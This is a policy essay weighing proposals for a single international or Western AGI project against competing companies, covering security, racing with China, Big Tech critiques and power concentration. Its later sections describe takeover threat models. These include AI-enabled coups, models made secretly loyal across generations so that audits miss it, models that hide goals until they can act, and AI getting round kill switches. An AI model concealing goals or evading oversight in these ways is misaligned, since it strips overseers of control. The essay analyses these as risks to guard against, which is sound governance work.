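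A single project could reproduce some of this scrutiny by using something like MAGIC's fallback network of laboratories and rewarding the laboratories for finding faults in one another's models. It could also give outside researchers enough access to repeat its tests. However, rival teams may start to race, and wider access makes the project's secrets harder to protect.

### A single target for thieves

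A project that makes no mistakes in training can still have its weights stolen by someone who ignores safety. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably help from the government's best security experts.

But a project holding all of the West's most advanced AI would be a more valuable target than any one company, so thieves would try harder to steal from it. Foreign governments might also attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. It could become so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had together. Governments could instead require strong security at several companies, or provide it themselves.

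Hadshar and Davidson cannot say which effects would be larger. They expect a single project to do more to keep model weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources to overcome strong defences and would have the most to gain. Anthropic cited the security of its weights as a main reason for delaying its next model, so at least one leading company has not yet reached the security standard it wants.

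### With China and without it

Hadshar and Davidson considered only a Western project. Their findings therefore apply better to MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI and Belfield's allied partnership than to MAGIC or GUARD, which would ideally include China.

A Western monopoly would leave the largest rivalry, between the United States and China, in place. The United States could increase its lead by pooling its computing power, then use the extra time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own developers. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off their chips. The American project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause at the critical moment. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that racing between the two countries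 would probably get worse, though they are very unsure. They oppose a single project overall, mainly because of the power it would hold.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports their worry about China's response, arguing that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and also reacted to their opponent's last move. A simple game can't predict how Beijing would behave, but the result is a reason to doubt that a larger American lead would make the race safer on both sides.

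Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Amodei estimates that the American lead now rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months. In Gan's example, the safe pace takes 51 months longer than the race, so even a year's lead would cover less than a quarter of the extra time. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China.

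A worldwide project would deal with that problem if China joined and kept to the agreement. Chinese scientists would share in the result, and their government would have less reason to race or to steal the weights. The project would still have to guard against criminals, countries that hadn't joined, and members running their own secret programmes. Rivalry between its teams and reliance on one approach to safety would also remain risks.

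A worldwide monopoly would have more trouble catching its own mistakes than a Western one. A Western project could still compare its models with Chinese ones and learn from researchers who had tried something else. If every country left frontier training to a single project, there would be no outside developer to find its errors.

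## Is it inconsistent to attack Big Tech and want a single developer?

Many supporters of a single developer belong to a movement that complains about how few companies control AI. If the complaint is sound, it seems to count against their own proposal. The apparent contradiction has three steps:

1. It is dangerous for a few organisations to control the most powerful AI.
2. An exclusive project would leave one organisation in control of it.
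3. Anyone who accepts the first statement should therefore oppose an exclusive project.

The second statement is true by definition. The first is ambiguous, because people object to the companies for several reasons, most of which have little to do with how many companies there are. The people who accept the first statement are also often not the people who propose an exclusive project.

### Who says what

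Hausenloy and colleagues took both positions in an October 2023 paper. They complained of a "closed-door" situation in which "a small group of companies continue with fast-paced, unfettered development", and they asked for MAGIC to have "a monopoly on the development of advanced AI models". They didn't discuss whether the two positions are consistent. But their complaint was mainly about secrecy, speed and lack of restraint, and they mentioned the size of the group only in passing.

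ControlAI's complaint is nearly the opposite. Its *Campaign Statement* grants that "many AI systems are benign" but objects to the "multiple competing efforts" to build superintelligence. Its current campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, asks governments to stop "anyone, anywhere" from creating it. The page carries an endorsement from Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who says the risks "cannot be left to voluntary commitments from corporations". Miotti has also criticised the companies' lobbying, which he discussed alongside comparisons to tobacco regulation in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (February 2026).

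The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind a well-known 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, is much blunter. Its *Protect what's human* begins by warning that "Big Tech is racing to build increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI systems". It names Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, and complains that policymakers "have repeatedly surrendered to Big Tech lobbyists". However, the institute asks readers of the page to help stop the development of superhuman AI, not to support a joint laboratory. It hosts Belfield's paper on its website, but that isn't the same as campaigning for a single developer.

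The two positions overlap most clearly in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 people and 313 organisations, including Miotti, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories agree that "AI monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship must be avoided." Less than three years earlier, Miotti had co-written a proposal for a worldwide AI monopoly. Another signatory is the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal for one international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work.

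Most of the language about billionaires and profits comes from other campaigns. A January 2026 petition by WeMove Europe (2026) about the EU's rules for digital companies used the slogan "Protect people, not billionaires!" The group is also a partner in People vs Big Tech's *Stop the digital rollback*, whose organisers projected messages onto EU buildings in Brussels and called on leaders to defend "people, democracy and fair competition". In the United States, Demand Progress opposed a ban on state AI laws, arguing that it would give Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI "even more unaccountable power". These groups want stricter rules for the companies, and the Brussels campaigners also want more competition among them. None of the three campaigns calls for an international laboratory.

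The slogans are easy to confuse. The title of a 2026 petition on the site Civic Shout, "Stop Big Tech from Building Uncontrollable AI", is about losing control of AI, while the title of a WeMove Europe petition from the same year, "AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!", is about who benefits from it. Alliances also put different people's words side by side. One press release against the same American ban quoted both the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who praised the safeguards that state lawmakers were introducing, and Alison Rice of Accountable Tech, who called the ban "a gift to Big Tech, full stop".

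Safety advocates also don't all want a single developer. In July, Thomas Larsen and others proposed that several companies in several countries develop AI slowly under an international deal, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They say slowing down would ease problems including the concentration of AI power in both companies and countries. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of Big Tech's best-known critics, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. The charge of inconsistency therefore applies to a fairly small group centred on Miotti and ControlAI.

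### Five complaints about the companies

Campaigners who say that Big Tech has too much power over AI may mean that there are too few firms, that the firms work for private profit, that the public can't hold them to account, that they race one another, or that they have too much influence over politics.

Only the complaint about too few firms directly conflicts with an exclusive project. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) makes this complaint in detail. Frontier developers expect whoever has the most capable general-purpose model to win most of the market, which could leave a few corporations with trillions of dollars and enormous bargaining power. Training such a model takes so much computing power that most organisations can't enter the market. The paper proposes combining many specialised models instead. Anyone who accepts this argument and thinks the solution is to have more developers has to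 reject MAGIC, whoever owns it.

The complaint about private profit is partly about who gets the money, which a joint project could change. But the Future of Life Institute also objects to what the companies are selling, which it describes as AI that will do people's jobs for their employers. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's later systems to automate a large share of paid work too. Ownership by several governments would not help workers who lost their jobs to those systems unless the governments passed on some of the gains.

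Lack of accountability is a different problem. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) warns that AI companies are acquiring "quasi-governance roles that historically belonged to public institutions". Giving those roles to a public body would answer the complaint if voters could, at least indirectly, overrule or replace the people running it. The number of developers doesn't determine whether they are accountable, since three companies can be as unaccountable as one.

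This question is particularly difficult for MAGIC because Hausenloy and colleagues object to secrecy and then propose a highly secretive laboratory. They could reasonably reply that a laboratory can keep out spies and still admit inspectors, but they don't say who the inspectors would be.

The risk of a race is an argument for an exclusive project, and it makes some traditional remedies for corporate power look dangerous. If a competition authority split one frontier developer into three, it might lower prices, but it would also add two competitors to the race. Competition law can also discourage cooperation that falls short of a merger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes companies that hesitate to work together on safety because regulators might treat it as illegal collusion. This fear can deter them even if it has no legal basis, and Anthropic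 has asked regulators to explain what the law allows. People who mainly fear a race will want competition rules relaxed for this purpose, but others may suspect a cartel if their main concern is monopoly.

The remaining complaint is about political influence. An exclusive project would take the most advanced AI away from the companies, which would lose some of their power to lobby but still have a strong interest in where governments set the limit on private training. A public producer can have political interests too. For example, China's tobacco regulator also runs the state company that makes nearly all the country's cigarettes, and the government earns a great deal from their sale. If a joint project produced large profits for its members, their finance ministries might become reluctant to slow it down.

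### Public monopolies and private ones

Someone can consistently object to private armies and want a national one. Most people accept that the state should have a monopoly on armed force, and they would be alarmed if several companies competed to provide it. The monopoly is tolerable because elected politicians command the army, parliaments fund it and courts can punish its officers. Advocates of a joint project can make the same argument about AI. They would then object to Sam Altman or Dario Amodei because the public never chose them and can't remove them, which would be just as true if fifty companies were developing frontier AI.

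Belfield thinks a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project led by "Big Tech or particular states". But the partnership he proposes would include the leading Western AI companies, so it would only partly replace private control with public control.

MAGIC would be more clearly public, but its advocates haven't described the equivalent of the parliament and the courts. A citizen of a member country could vote for a government, and that government's representative might have one vote among many. Citizens of China, which Hausenloy and colleagues hope will help to lead the project, couldn't even vote for their government. *A Narrow Path* does somewhat better with its separate Commission, but it too leaves open who would direct the laboratory.

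The Pro-Human Declaration also sets a higher standard than public ownership. It calls for major decisions about AI's role in society to have democratic support and rejects "unilateral corporate or government decree". By that standard, a treaty body run by officials whom nobody could remove would fail for much the same reason as a company. Public control can therefore make the two positions consistent only if the project has a working system of accountability, which the MAGIC paper doesn't provide.

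### How much would the monopoly cover?

Advocates can also reply that they want a monopoly only over the most dangerous work. By international agreement, two laboratories, one American and one Russian, hold the remaining stocks of smallpox virus, and few people would say this harms competition among drug companies. Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC likewise "would not hinder the majority of current AI development".

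That may well be true of most AI systems, since most are small, but it is much less convincing for the systems that make the companies powerful. MAGIC's limit is so low that the monopoly would cover nearly everything people now call frontier AI, including the products that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to the public.

Competition in narrow AI might not protect anyone from the monopolist. General-purpose AI could become something like electricity, which almost every business needs. Even if thousands of factories compete, a single supplier that sells power to all of them can ruin any one by cutting it off. MAGIC could have similar power over companies that built narrow products with its discoveries.

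This defence works better for *A Narrow Path*, which would let licensed companies work well above MAGIC's limit and leave only the most dangerous work to GUARD. But if regulators strictly enforced the plan's rule that developers must be able to predict a model's abilities, companies could do little more than they could under MAGIC.

ControlAI's current campaign avoids most of the problem by targeting superintelligence, which it defines as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Nobody sells such a system, so a ban on building one wouldn't in itself take any existing product away from customers. It might still do so in practice, because regulators who couldn't tell how close a system was to superintelligence would have to set the limit some way below it.

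### Would sharing the benefits be enough?

People dislike monopolies partly because a monopolist can charge high prices and keep the money. A joint project could share its discoveries and profits among all its members. Norway does something similar with its oil revenue, which the state puts into one enormous fund that belongs to the public. Few Norwegians would prefer several competing companies to have that money.

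MAGIC's benefits would go to its member states, and Hausenloy and colleagues don't require governments to pass any of them on to their citizens. Neither MAGIC nor GUARD yet has the features that make Norway's fund trustworthy, such as published accounts and rules on how much the government may spend.

Even a fair division of profits would leave open the question of control. The Pro-Human Declaration lists "Shared Prosperity" and "No AI Monopolies" as separate principles, so a monopoly that shared its profits would meet only the first.

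In the opinion poll published with the declaration, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69 per cent of 1,004 likely American voters wanted to prevent AI monopolies and make sure that the benefits were shared broadly. Another 16 per cent preferred the opposing statement, that concentration is natural and that policy shouldn't punish size through antitrust law or forced sharing. The mention of antitrust law suggests that respondents were thinking about companies. Because the poll asked about monopoly and the sharing of benefits together, it can't show how voters would feel about a public monopoly that shared everything.

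### A race or a market?

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that frontier AI lacks the features that make competition useful. In an ordinary market, customers can tell a good product from a bad one, and a company that makes a serious mistake bears the consequences. With AI that could escape human control, buyers can't see the danger, and the harm would reach people who never bought anything. *Beyond Monoliths* opposes concentration but supports part of this reply, arguing that frontier companies have reasons to look too little for risks, and to report too few of them, so that they can release models sooner.

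Advocates might go further and say that a competitive market isn't possible. If the winner takes nearly everything, the choice is between a monopolist that governments set up on purpose and one that happened to win. The evidence that the market works this way is weak so far. It has few competitors and could still end up with a single winner, but several years of very expensive competition haven't produced one.

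However, ending a race doesn't require a monopoly if governments can impose common limits on several companies. Hausenloy and colleagues' own historical examples look more like such limits. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and the replacement of leaded petrol. In both cases, governments restricted a harmful product and companies competed to sell safer ones, without an international body taking over the manufacture of refrigerants or petrol.

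Hausenloy and colleagues could answer that those governments knew which substitutes were safe, while nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. That is a good reason to forbid the dangerous product, but not obviously a reason to let one organisation keep making it.

### Konwinski's case against centralising

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, attacked the idea that safety requires fewer people working at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and says that the instinct to centralise access can therefore seem reasonable. But he thinks it has become one of the least examined assumptions in the debate, and that it is leading to a world in which a few private companies decide who may do frontier research.

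Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy under which one of the company's products could give worse answers, without disclosing it, to users who appeared to be using it to train a competing AI. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski says the real problem was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He grants that many leaders of the frontier companies are thoughtful people, but argues that good intentions do not amount to a system of governance.

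He also argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many people could challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes. If AI could threaten humanity, he says, more of the best researchers should be studying it, but at present they can work at the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. He compares this with the early internet, which could have become a closed system controlled by telephone and computer companies. Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and others kept its foundations open, and whole industries grew on top of them.

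Konwinski criticizes private companies, so it isn't obvious how much of his criticism applies to a joint project. He objects that Anthropic made a public decision without any authority to do so. A treaty body would have that authority, at least from the governments that ratified the treaty. But his argument about finding mistakes applies even more strongly to MAGIC than to the companies, because a researcher who disagreed with MAGIC would have no other frontier laboratory to apply to, whereas one who disagrees with Anthropic can apply to Google.

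MAGIC's advocates have some good replies. Aviation became safer through open investigation, but regulators also certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers and can ground a whole fleet. The internet comparison is weaker still, because publishing a network protocol didn't give anyone a weapon. The subtitle of *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. That could be true of models that defenders need to find software flaws, but false of a model that can design a pathogen.

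Konwinski's own proposal is a publicly and philanthropically funded "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. He rejects "openness at all costs" but doesn't explain how the commons would stop a dangerous model from spreading. He also accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, although he hopes that scarcity would encourage new ideas. Those companies would therefore probably still control the most capable systems. He warns persuasively about what would be lost under a monopoly, but his plan for ending the companies' control is less convincing.

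### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Some critics suspect that talk of catastrophe helps the largest companies. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. On this view, established firms welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them, and safety advocates who attack Big Tech would be helping the companies they criticize. The MAGIC paper gives critics some grounds for this suspicion, since its examples of people calling for international AI governance include Altman and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft.

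Licensing can favour large firms, because any fixed cost of applying adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller training run. ControlAI has proposed a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs roughly $2 an hour to rent, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost around $14 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a licence application cost $5 million to prepare. That would add more than a third to the cost of this run, but only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $5 billion run. Regulators could reduce this disparity by helping small applicants or charging in proportion to the size of the run.

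The rules would matter less at the frontier, where cost already keeps start-ups out. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. MAGIC would also do little to protect incumbents such as OpenAI and Google, since it would forbid them to train the models they sell.

The companies' lobbying also fits the accusation poorly. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports research that found the industry's most common messages were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape", often as preparation for demands to deregulate. The researchers also found large political donations, and former policymakers who went on to work for AI companies. The industry seems to mostly want fewer rules. Companies may still support a particular rule because it hurts a rival, and the same donations and contacts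 could help them shape any law that does pass.

The suspicion is most reasonable when a joint project would include the companies. Belfield would make them partners, and MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more of them to build its models. A company that won such a contract might get public money and protection from competitors, which would benefit it more than any licensing law could. Advocates who attack Big Tech ought to say whether they would allow this, because their remedy could end up helping the firms they criticise.

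### A problem of wording more than logic

Someone can consistently believe that unaccountable companies shouldn't race to build dangerous AI and that one accountable public body should develop it slowly instead. The charge of inconsistency assumes that control by a few organisations is always the problem. Someone who holds both beliefs rejects that assumption and objects to control by these particular companies, which are under pressure to race and which nobody can stop.

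But most of that position depends on conditions, and the MAGIC paper doesn't state the important ones. The public would need some way to remove the project's leaders, the monopoly would have to be narrow, and the benefits would have to reach people as well as governments. Without them, advocates are asking the public to trust a small group with enormous power because its aims are good, though they refuse when a company asks for the same trust. *A Narrow Path* comes closer to meeting these conditions.

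The Pro-Human Declaration is harder to defend, because an exclusive project would concentrate power over frontier AI by design and make it a crime to start a rival company. The declaration condemns only those monopolies that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship", which might leave room for a well-run public one, but that reading is legalistic. Miotti and ControlAI have a better defence, because by 2026 they were campaigning for a ban on superintelligence instead of for MAGIC, and a ban gives nobody a monopoly. That doesn't entirely settle the matter, since GUARD could exist alongside a ban and still have exclusive rights over the most advanced work that the law permitted.

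The declaration also calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, but it does not specify who could build it after that. Its signatories probably have very different views on this. They include trade unions, churches, technology businesses and long-standing critics of corporate monopoly, and some of them presumably want more developers. Those signatories would have reason to feel misled if they learned that others had proposed a single developer for the whole world. The phrase "private monopolies" instead of "monopolies" would have warned them, although fewer might then have signed.

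## Would a joint project's power be less dangerous than the companies'?

A joint project would have the advantage of answering to governments, whereas a company answers mainly to its founders and investors. But rivals, customers and the state all limit what a company can do, and an exclusive project would escape most of those limits. As long as the limits on companies work, a joint project's power would probably be more dangerous than the companies'. This could change if one company, or one government acting alone, were about to get far ahead of everyone else.

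### How merging developers adds power

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have the computers, staff and models that are now divided among several companies, and no Western rival would be left to expose its misconduct. Rivals also push one another to show that their systems serve customers and aren't secretly biased towards the developer.

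Outsiders would probably also get less access to advanced AI. Companies lose business to competitors if they sell their best models late or charge too much for them, and a monopoly wouldn't face that pressure. Hadshar and Davidson are concerned about future systems so capable that anyone without them would have little power to bargain with the project or resist it.

The project would also grow closer to the state. The US government will work with AI developers however many there are, but its attention is limited, so a single project would get more of it than any one of several companies would. The project would also get government resources that the companies lack. The government and the project would then be less independent of each other and less able to check each other. A multinational project should have less of this problem because its member governments can disagree, though in MacAskill's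 Intelsat for AGI, the United States would decide most everyday matters alone.

Good design could reduce all of these effects. Hadshar and Davidson suggest forbidding the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. The project could also do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. But they think such rules would protect the public less reliably than competition does. A company has to keep selling good models to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its models only because a policy required it to, and the people in charge could change the policy.

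### One Western project or one American project?

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising Western development is "probably net bad", but they are very uncertain, and they think nobody should be confident that it would be good. They could be wrong if only a single project can protect its model weights from theft, if governments turn out to be unable to regulate several companies, or if China can't speed up in response. They could also be wrong if somebody designs safeguards strong enough to control a single project, although they haven't seen a convincing set.

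Hadshar and Davidson's verdict also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many safety researchers' estimates. Suppose a merger would remove a quarter of the risk of an AI takeover but add five percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 8 per cent should oppose the merger, because it would remove only two points of risk and add five, while someone who puts it at 60 per cent should support it, because it would remove fifteen. Hadshar and Davidson say they haven't modelled this trade-off, but it probably explains much of their disagreement with MAGIC's advocates, who fear extinction more.

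MacAskill came to a more favourable view in January 2026. He tentatively thinks that an international project, led by democracies, is the most desirable feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence. That seems to contradict Hadshar and Davidson until one looks at what he compares it with:

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | No single country has full control; more legitimacy; a formal agreement to share benefits; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy; more countries that could leak secrets |
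| Regulated private companies | Less racing; probably better security | Concentration and abuse of power; less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian governments; no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; China less likely to join |

On grounds of power, MacAskill prefers an international project only to a purely American one. When he compares it with regulated companies, he considers concentration of power a disadvantage of the project, as Hadshar and Davidson do. According to a summary of an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought explored an international project mainly as a safer alternative to a US-only one.

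The more relevant comparison depends on what governments are likely to do anyway. If Washington is about to take over the leading companies, bringing in eight allies would probably make the result less dangerous. But if several companies would otherwise carry on under decent regulation, the joint project would remove existing checks.

Some people argue that rising training costs will centralise development anyway. Hadshar and Davidson point out that this needn't leave only one developer. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. They agree that if centralisation were inevitable, it would be better to push for a good version early.

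### How a few people could take over a country

A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and a coup will fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots.

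The most open way to seize power would be to replace people with AI that obeys one person. A head of state might insist that military robots follow his orders because he is the commander-in-chief. In a crisis where a rival country was deploying its own robots, the armed forces might accept this without settling what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop everyone else from intervening.

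A leader could also seize power in secret. The head of an AI project might replace most of the researchers with AI systems that follow instructions, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor. The armed forces might eventually buy robots designed by these systems, and inspectors might find nothing wrong with them. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, though those deceptions are crude. Davidson and colleagues think it would currently be very hard for anyone to put a secret loyalty into a major model without coworkers noticing, but they worry that AI systems will replace those coworkers.

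Even without robots in the army, a few people could gain a decisive advantage by keeping the best AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that matches human experts. A president with sole access to these copies could use them to win elections, find legal loopholes, watch opponents and hack military systems.

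In one of their scenarios, the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single director in 2030, and he gradually replaces his staff with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. Security tests miss this because no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

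Davidson and colleagues think the risk is serious with several developers too. A company's chief executive may find it particularly easy to demand AI that obeys only him. But they consider the danger significantly higher with a single project, because outsiders would have no comparable AI with which to check its models. If the project used its own AI for the checks, that AI might have the same hidden loyalty. The armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so a flaw or hidden loyalty could affect all their systems at once, whereas AI systems from several developers could monitor one another.

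These scenarios are speculative because they require AI well beyond today's, and most also require governments to hand it a great deal of military or official work. The argument about relying on one supplier is stronger, because it applies to any flaw that inspectors miss. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI unless they must to reduce other risks. If governments do centralise it, they say, legislatures, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project, and several organisations should be able to sell access to its models. A joint project could have allied oversight from the start, but under MAGIC's design there would be no other suppliers.

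### Could the first AGI project govern the world?

MacAskill and Hadshar's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might itself become a world government without anyone planning it, rather than take over an existing state in a coup.

They first assume that the developers can make AGI follow the goals they choose. Someone then has to choose those goals, settle unclear cases and decide on later changes, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If AGI can improve AI quickly, it may soon lead to superintelligence. The project might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. Its board would decide whether to give power back, for instance by publishing the project's models.

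This outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim to know any of these things. They say bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up, in which case existing governments would cope. The outcome is much less likely if progress is slower and spread over many developers.

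They think a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government. Its own state starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. Nobody has that authority over a project run by a powerful state, although other countries might threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment unless they got access to the model weights. A consortium of countries would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country because it would have more military power, might control the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer strong countries outside to oppose it.

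Each country that joins a joint project can object from the inside but can no longer resist from the outside, which is awkward for the project's advocates. MAGIC would leave the fewest governments outside, because its advocates want the United States, China and eventually every other country to take part.

MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a multilateral government project if a world government is a serious possibility. They argue that companies' rules weren't designed for political power, and that a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. They also expect that a government would seize any company that got close to such power, in a hurry and without allies. A planned coalition of democracies would at least give several elected governments some control. They add that this argument covers only one scenario and doesn't settle whether a joint project is best overall.

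They would leave authoritarian countries out of the voting, partly because a world democracy isn't feasible and partly because they think it would gain little. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people makes the number of people represented 100 million times larger. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion makes it only about ten times larger. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a project.

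The calculation includes everyone whose government has a seat, whether or not that government has any influence. If one member holds a majority of the votes and can make most decisions alone, the other members' citizens have formal representation but little influence.

### Would the safeguards hold?

Most proposed safeguards are meant to stop one government from taking the project for itself. MacAskill suggests shared kill switches, divided model weights and supermajority votes, but he doesn't examine whether they would still work against a project whose AI was much more capable than anyone else's. It would also help to know how many governments would have to collude to defeat each safeguard.

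If the leader of any one of the nine founding countries could use the kill switches in the data centres, a government that wanted to seize the project would need all eight others to cooperate or stand aside. If four leaders had to act together to use the switches, it would need only five others.

That count assumes the switches work. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, whose government could send soldiers and engineers to disconnect the switches there without foreign help. The allies could still shut down the other half. This would be a serious loss to a government that had just seized the project, and the prospect of it might deter an attempt.

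The kill switches would be much less useful once the project was far ahead. Its AI might find a way round them, or somebody might copy its weights to other computers before the switches were used. By then, member countries might also depend on the project's AI to run power grids, hospitals and armies, so a leader who used the switch would hurt their own people.

Six of the nine founders would have to combine their parts of the key to decrypt the weights, so a rebellious government would need five accomplices. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key so that six parts are enough to recover it and five reveal nothing about it.

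Model weights are hardest to protect while the model is in use, because computers normally have to decrypt them to run it. A model that serves millions of people runs all the time. Unless special hardware keeps the weights hidden even during use, whoever controls the data centre could try to copy them.

Even perfect encryption would protect only the models that already exist. A government with half of the project's computers, and engineers who remembered how they trained the last model, could train another. If the project's AI could do most of the research itself, that might not take long. Dividing the weights would delay a takeover, perhaps long enough for other countries to react, but wouldn't prevent one.

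**Supermajorities.** A major decision would need the consent of six of the nine founding governments, so no single government could, for example, change whom the AI obeys. MacAskill thinks this would work partly because few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. If each leader had a 1 in 10 chance of wanting to, independently of the others, the chance that at least six of the nine wanted to at the same time would be about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a project run by a single government.

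The real chance would be higher, because the founders wouldn't act independently. The same crisis could make several governments more authoritarian at once, and the United States could pressure allies that rely on it for defence. The rule would still be a considerable improvement on control by one leader.

But Hadshar and Davidson ask what would concretely stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became enormously powerful. A supermajority rule could not do so unless it were backed by the switches, the divided weights or an outside army.

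The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would let states keep the power to stop the project themselves. An international organisation would put most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and supervise AI development there. It could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. A large minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the computers remotely, even if the organisation objected. In a project with 50 members, 15 could order a shutdown, so anyone trying to prevent one would have to keep at least 36 from voting for it.

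If the switches failed, any country with suitable missiles could destroy the data centres, which the organisation would deliberately build far from cities. The idea comes from "mutual assured AI malfunction", the theory that powerful states will sabotage a rival's AI rather than let it dominate them. The project could defeat this safeguard only by winning over or disarming every country able to strike, which would be much harder than getting around a vote, contract or encryption scheme.

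It is also the only one of the four safeguards that doesn't depend on the project's own equipment, so it should last longest once the project is ahead. The case for it assumes that even a country like the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar think a much faster takeover is possible, in which superintelligence disarms other countries before they can respond, making the missiles useless by the time anyone is sure they are needed.

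The drawback is that many countries would be able to wreck the project, and some might do so because of a false alarm or threaten to do so as blackmail. A missile attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, even if the attacker had given several warnings. The attack also would not destroy a copy of the weights hidden elsewhere.

A larger gap in the safeguards is that they all depend on governments noticing that something is wrong. A director whose staff had been replaced by obedient AI could create the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe without any government colluding. The member states would still vote and keep their switches, but they would be taking advice from a system that served someone else. A rule against such loyalties, like the one in MacAskill's plan, would help only if members could reliably check for them.

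Davidson and colleagues suggest giving independent auditors access to a model's workings, its training data and the records of how developers built it. They also suggest having several people review every change to the training code and separate teams control different stages of development, so that one insider can't tamper with the model alone. A joint project could begin using these measures at once, but its auditors would have weaker AI than the project itself. If there were several developers instead, an auditor could use one company's model to examine another's.

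### Who can check Anthropic?

Companies don't give the public much control either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes in unusual detail who runs a frontier developer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

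The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

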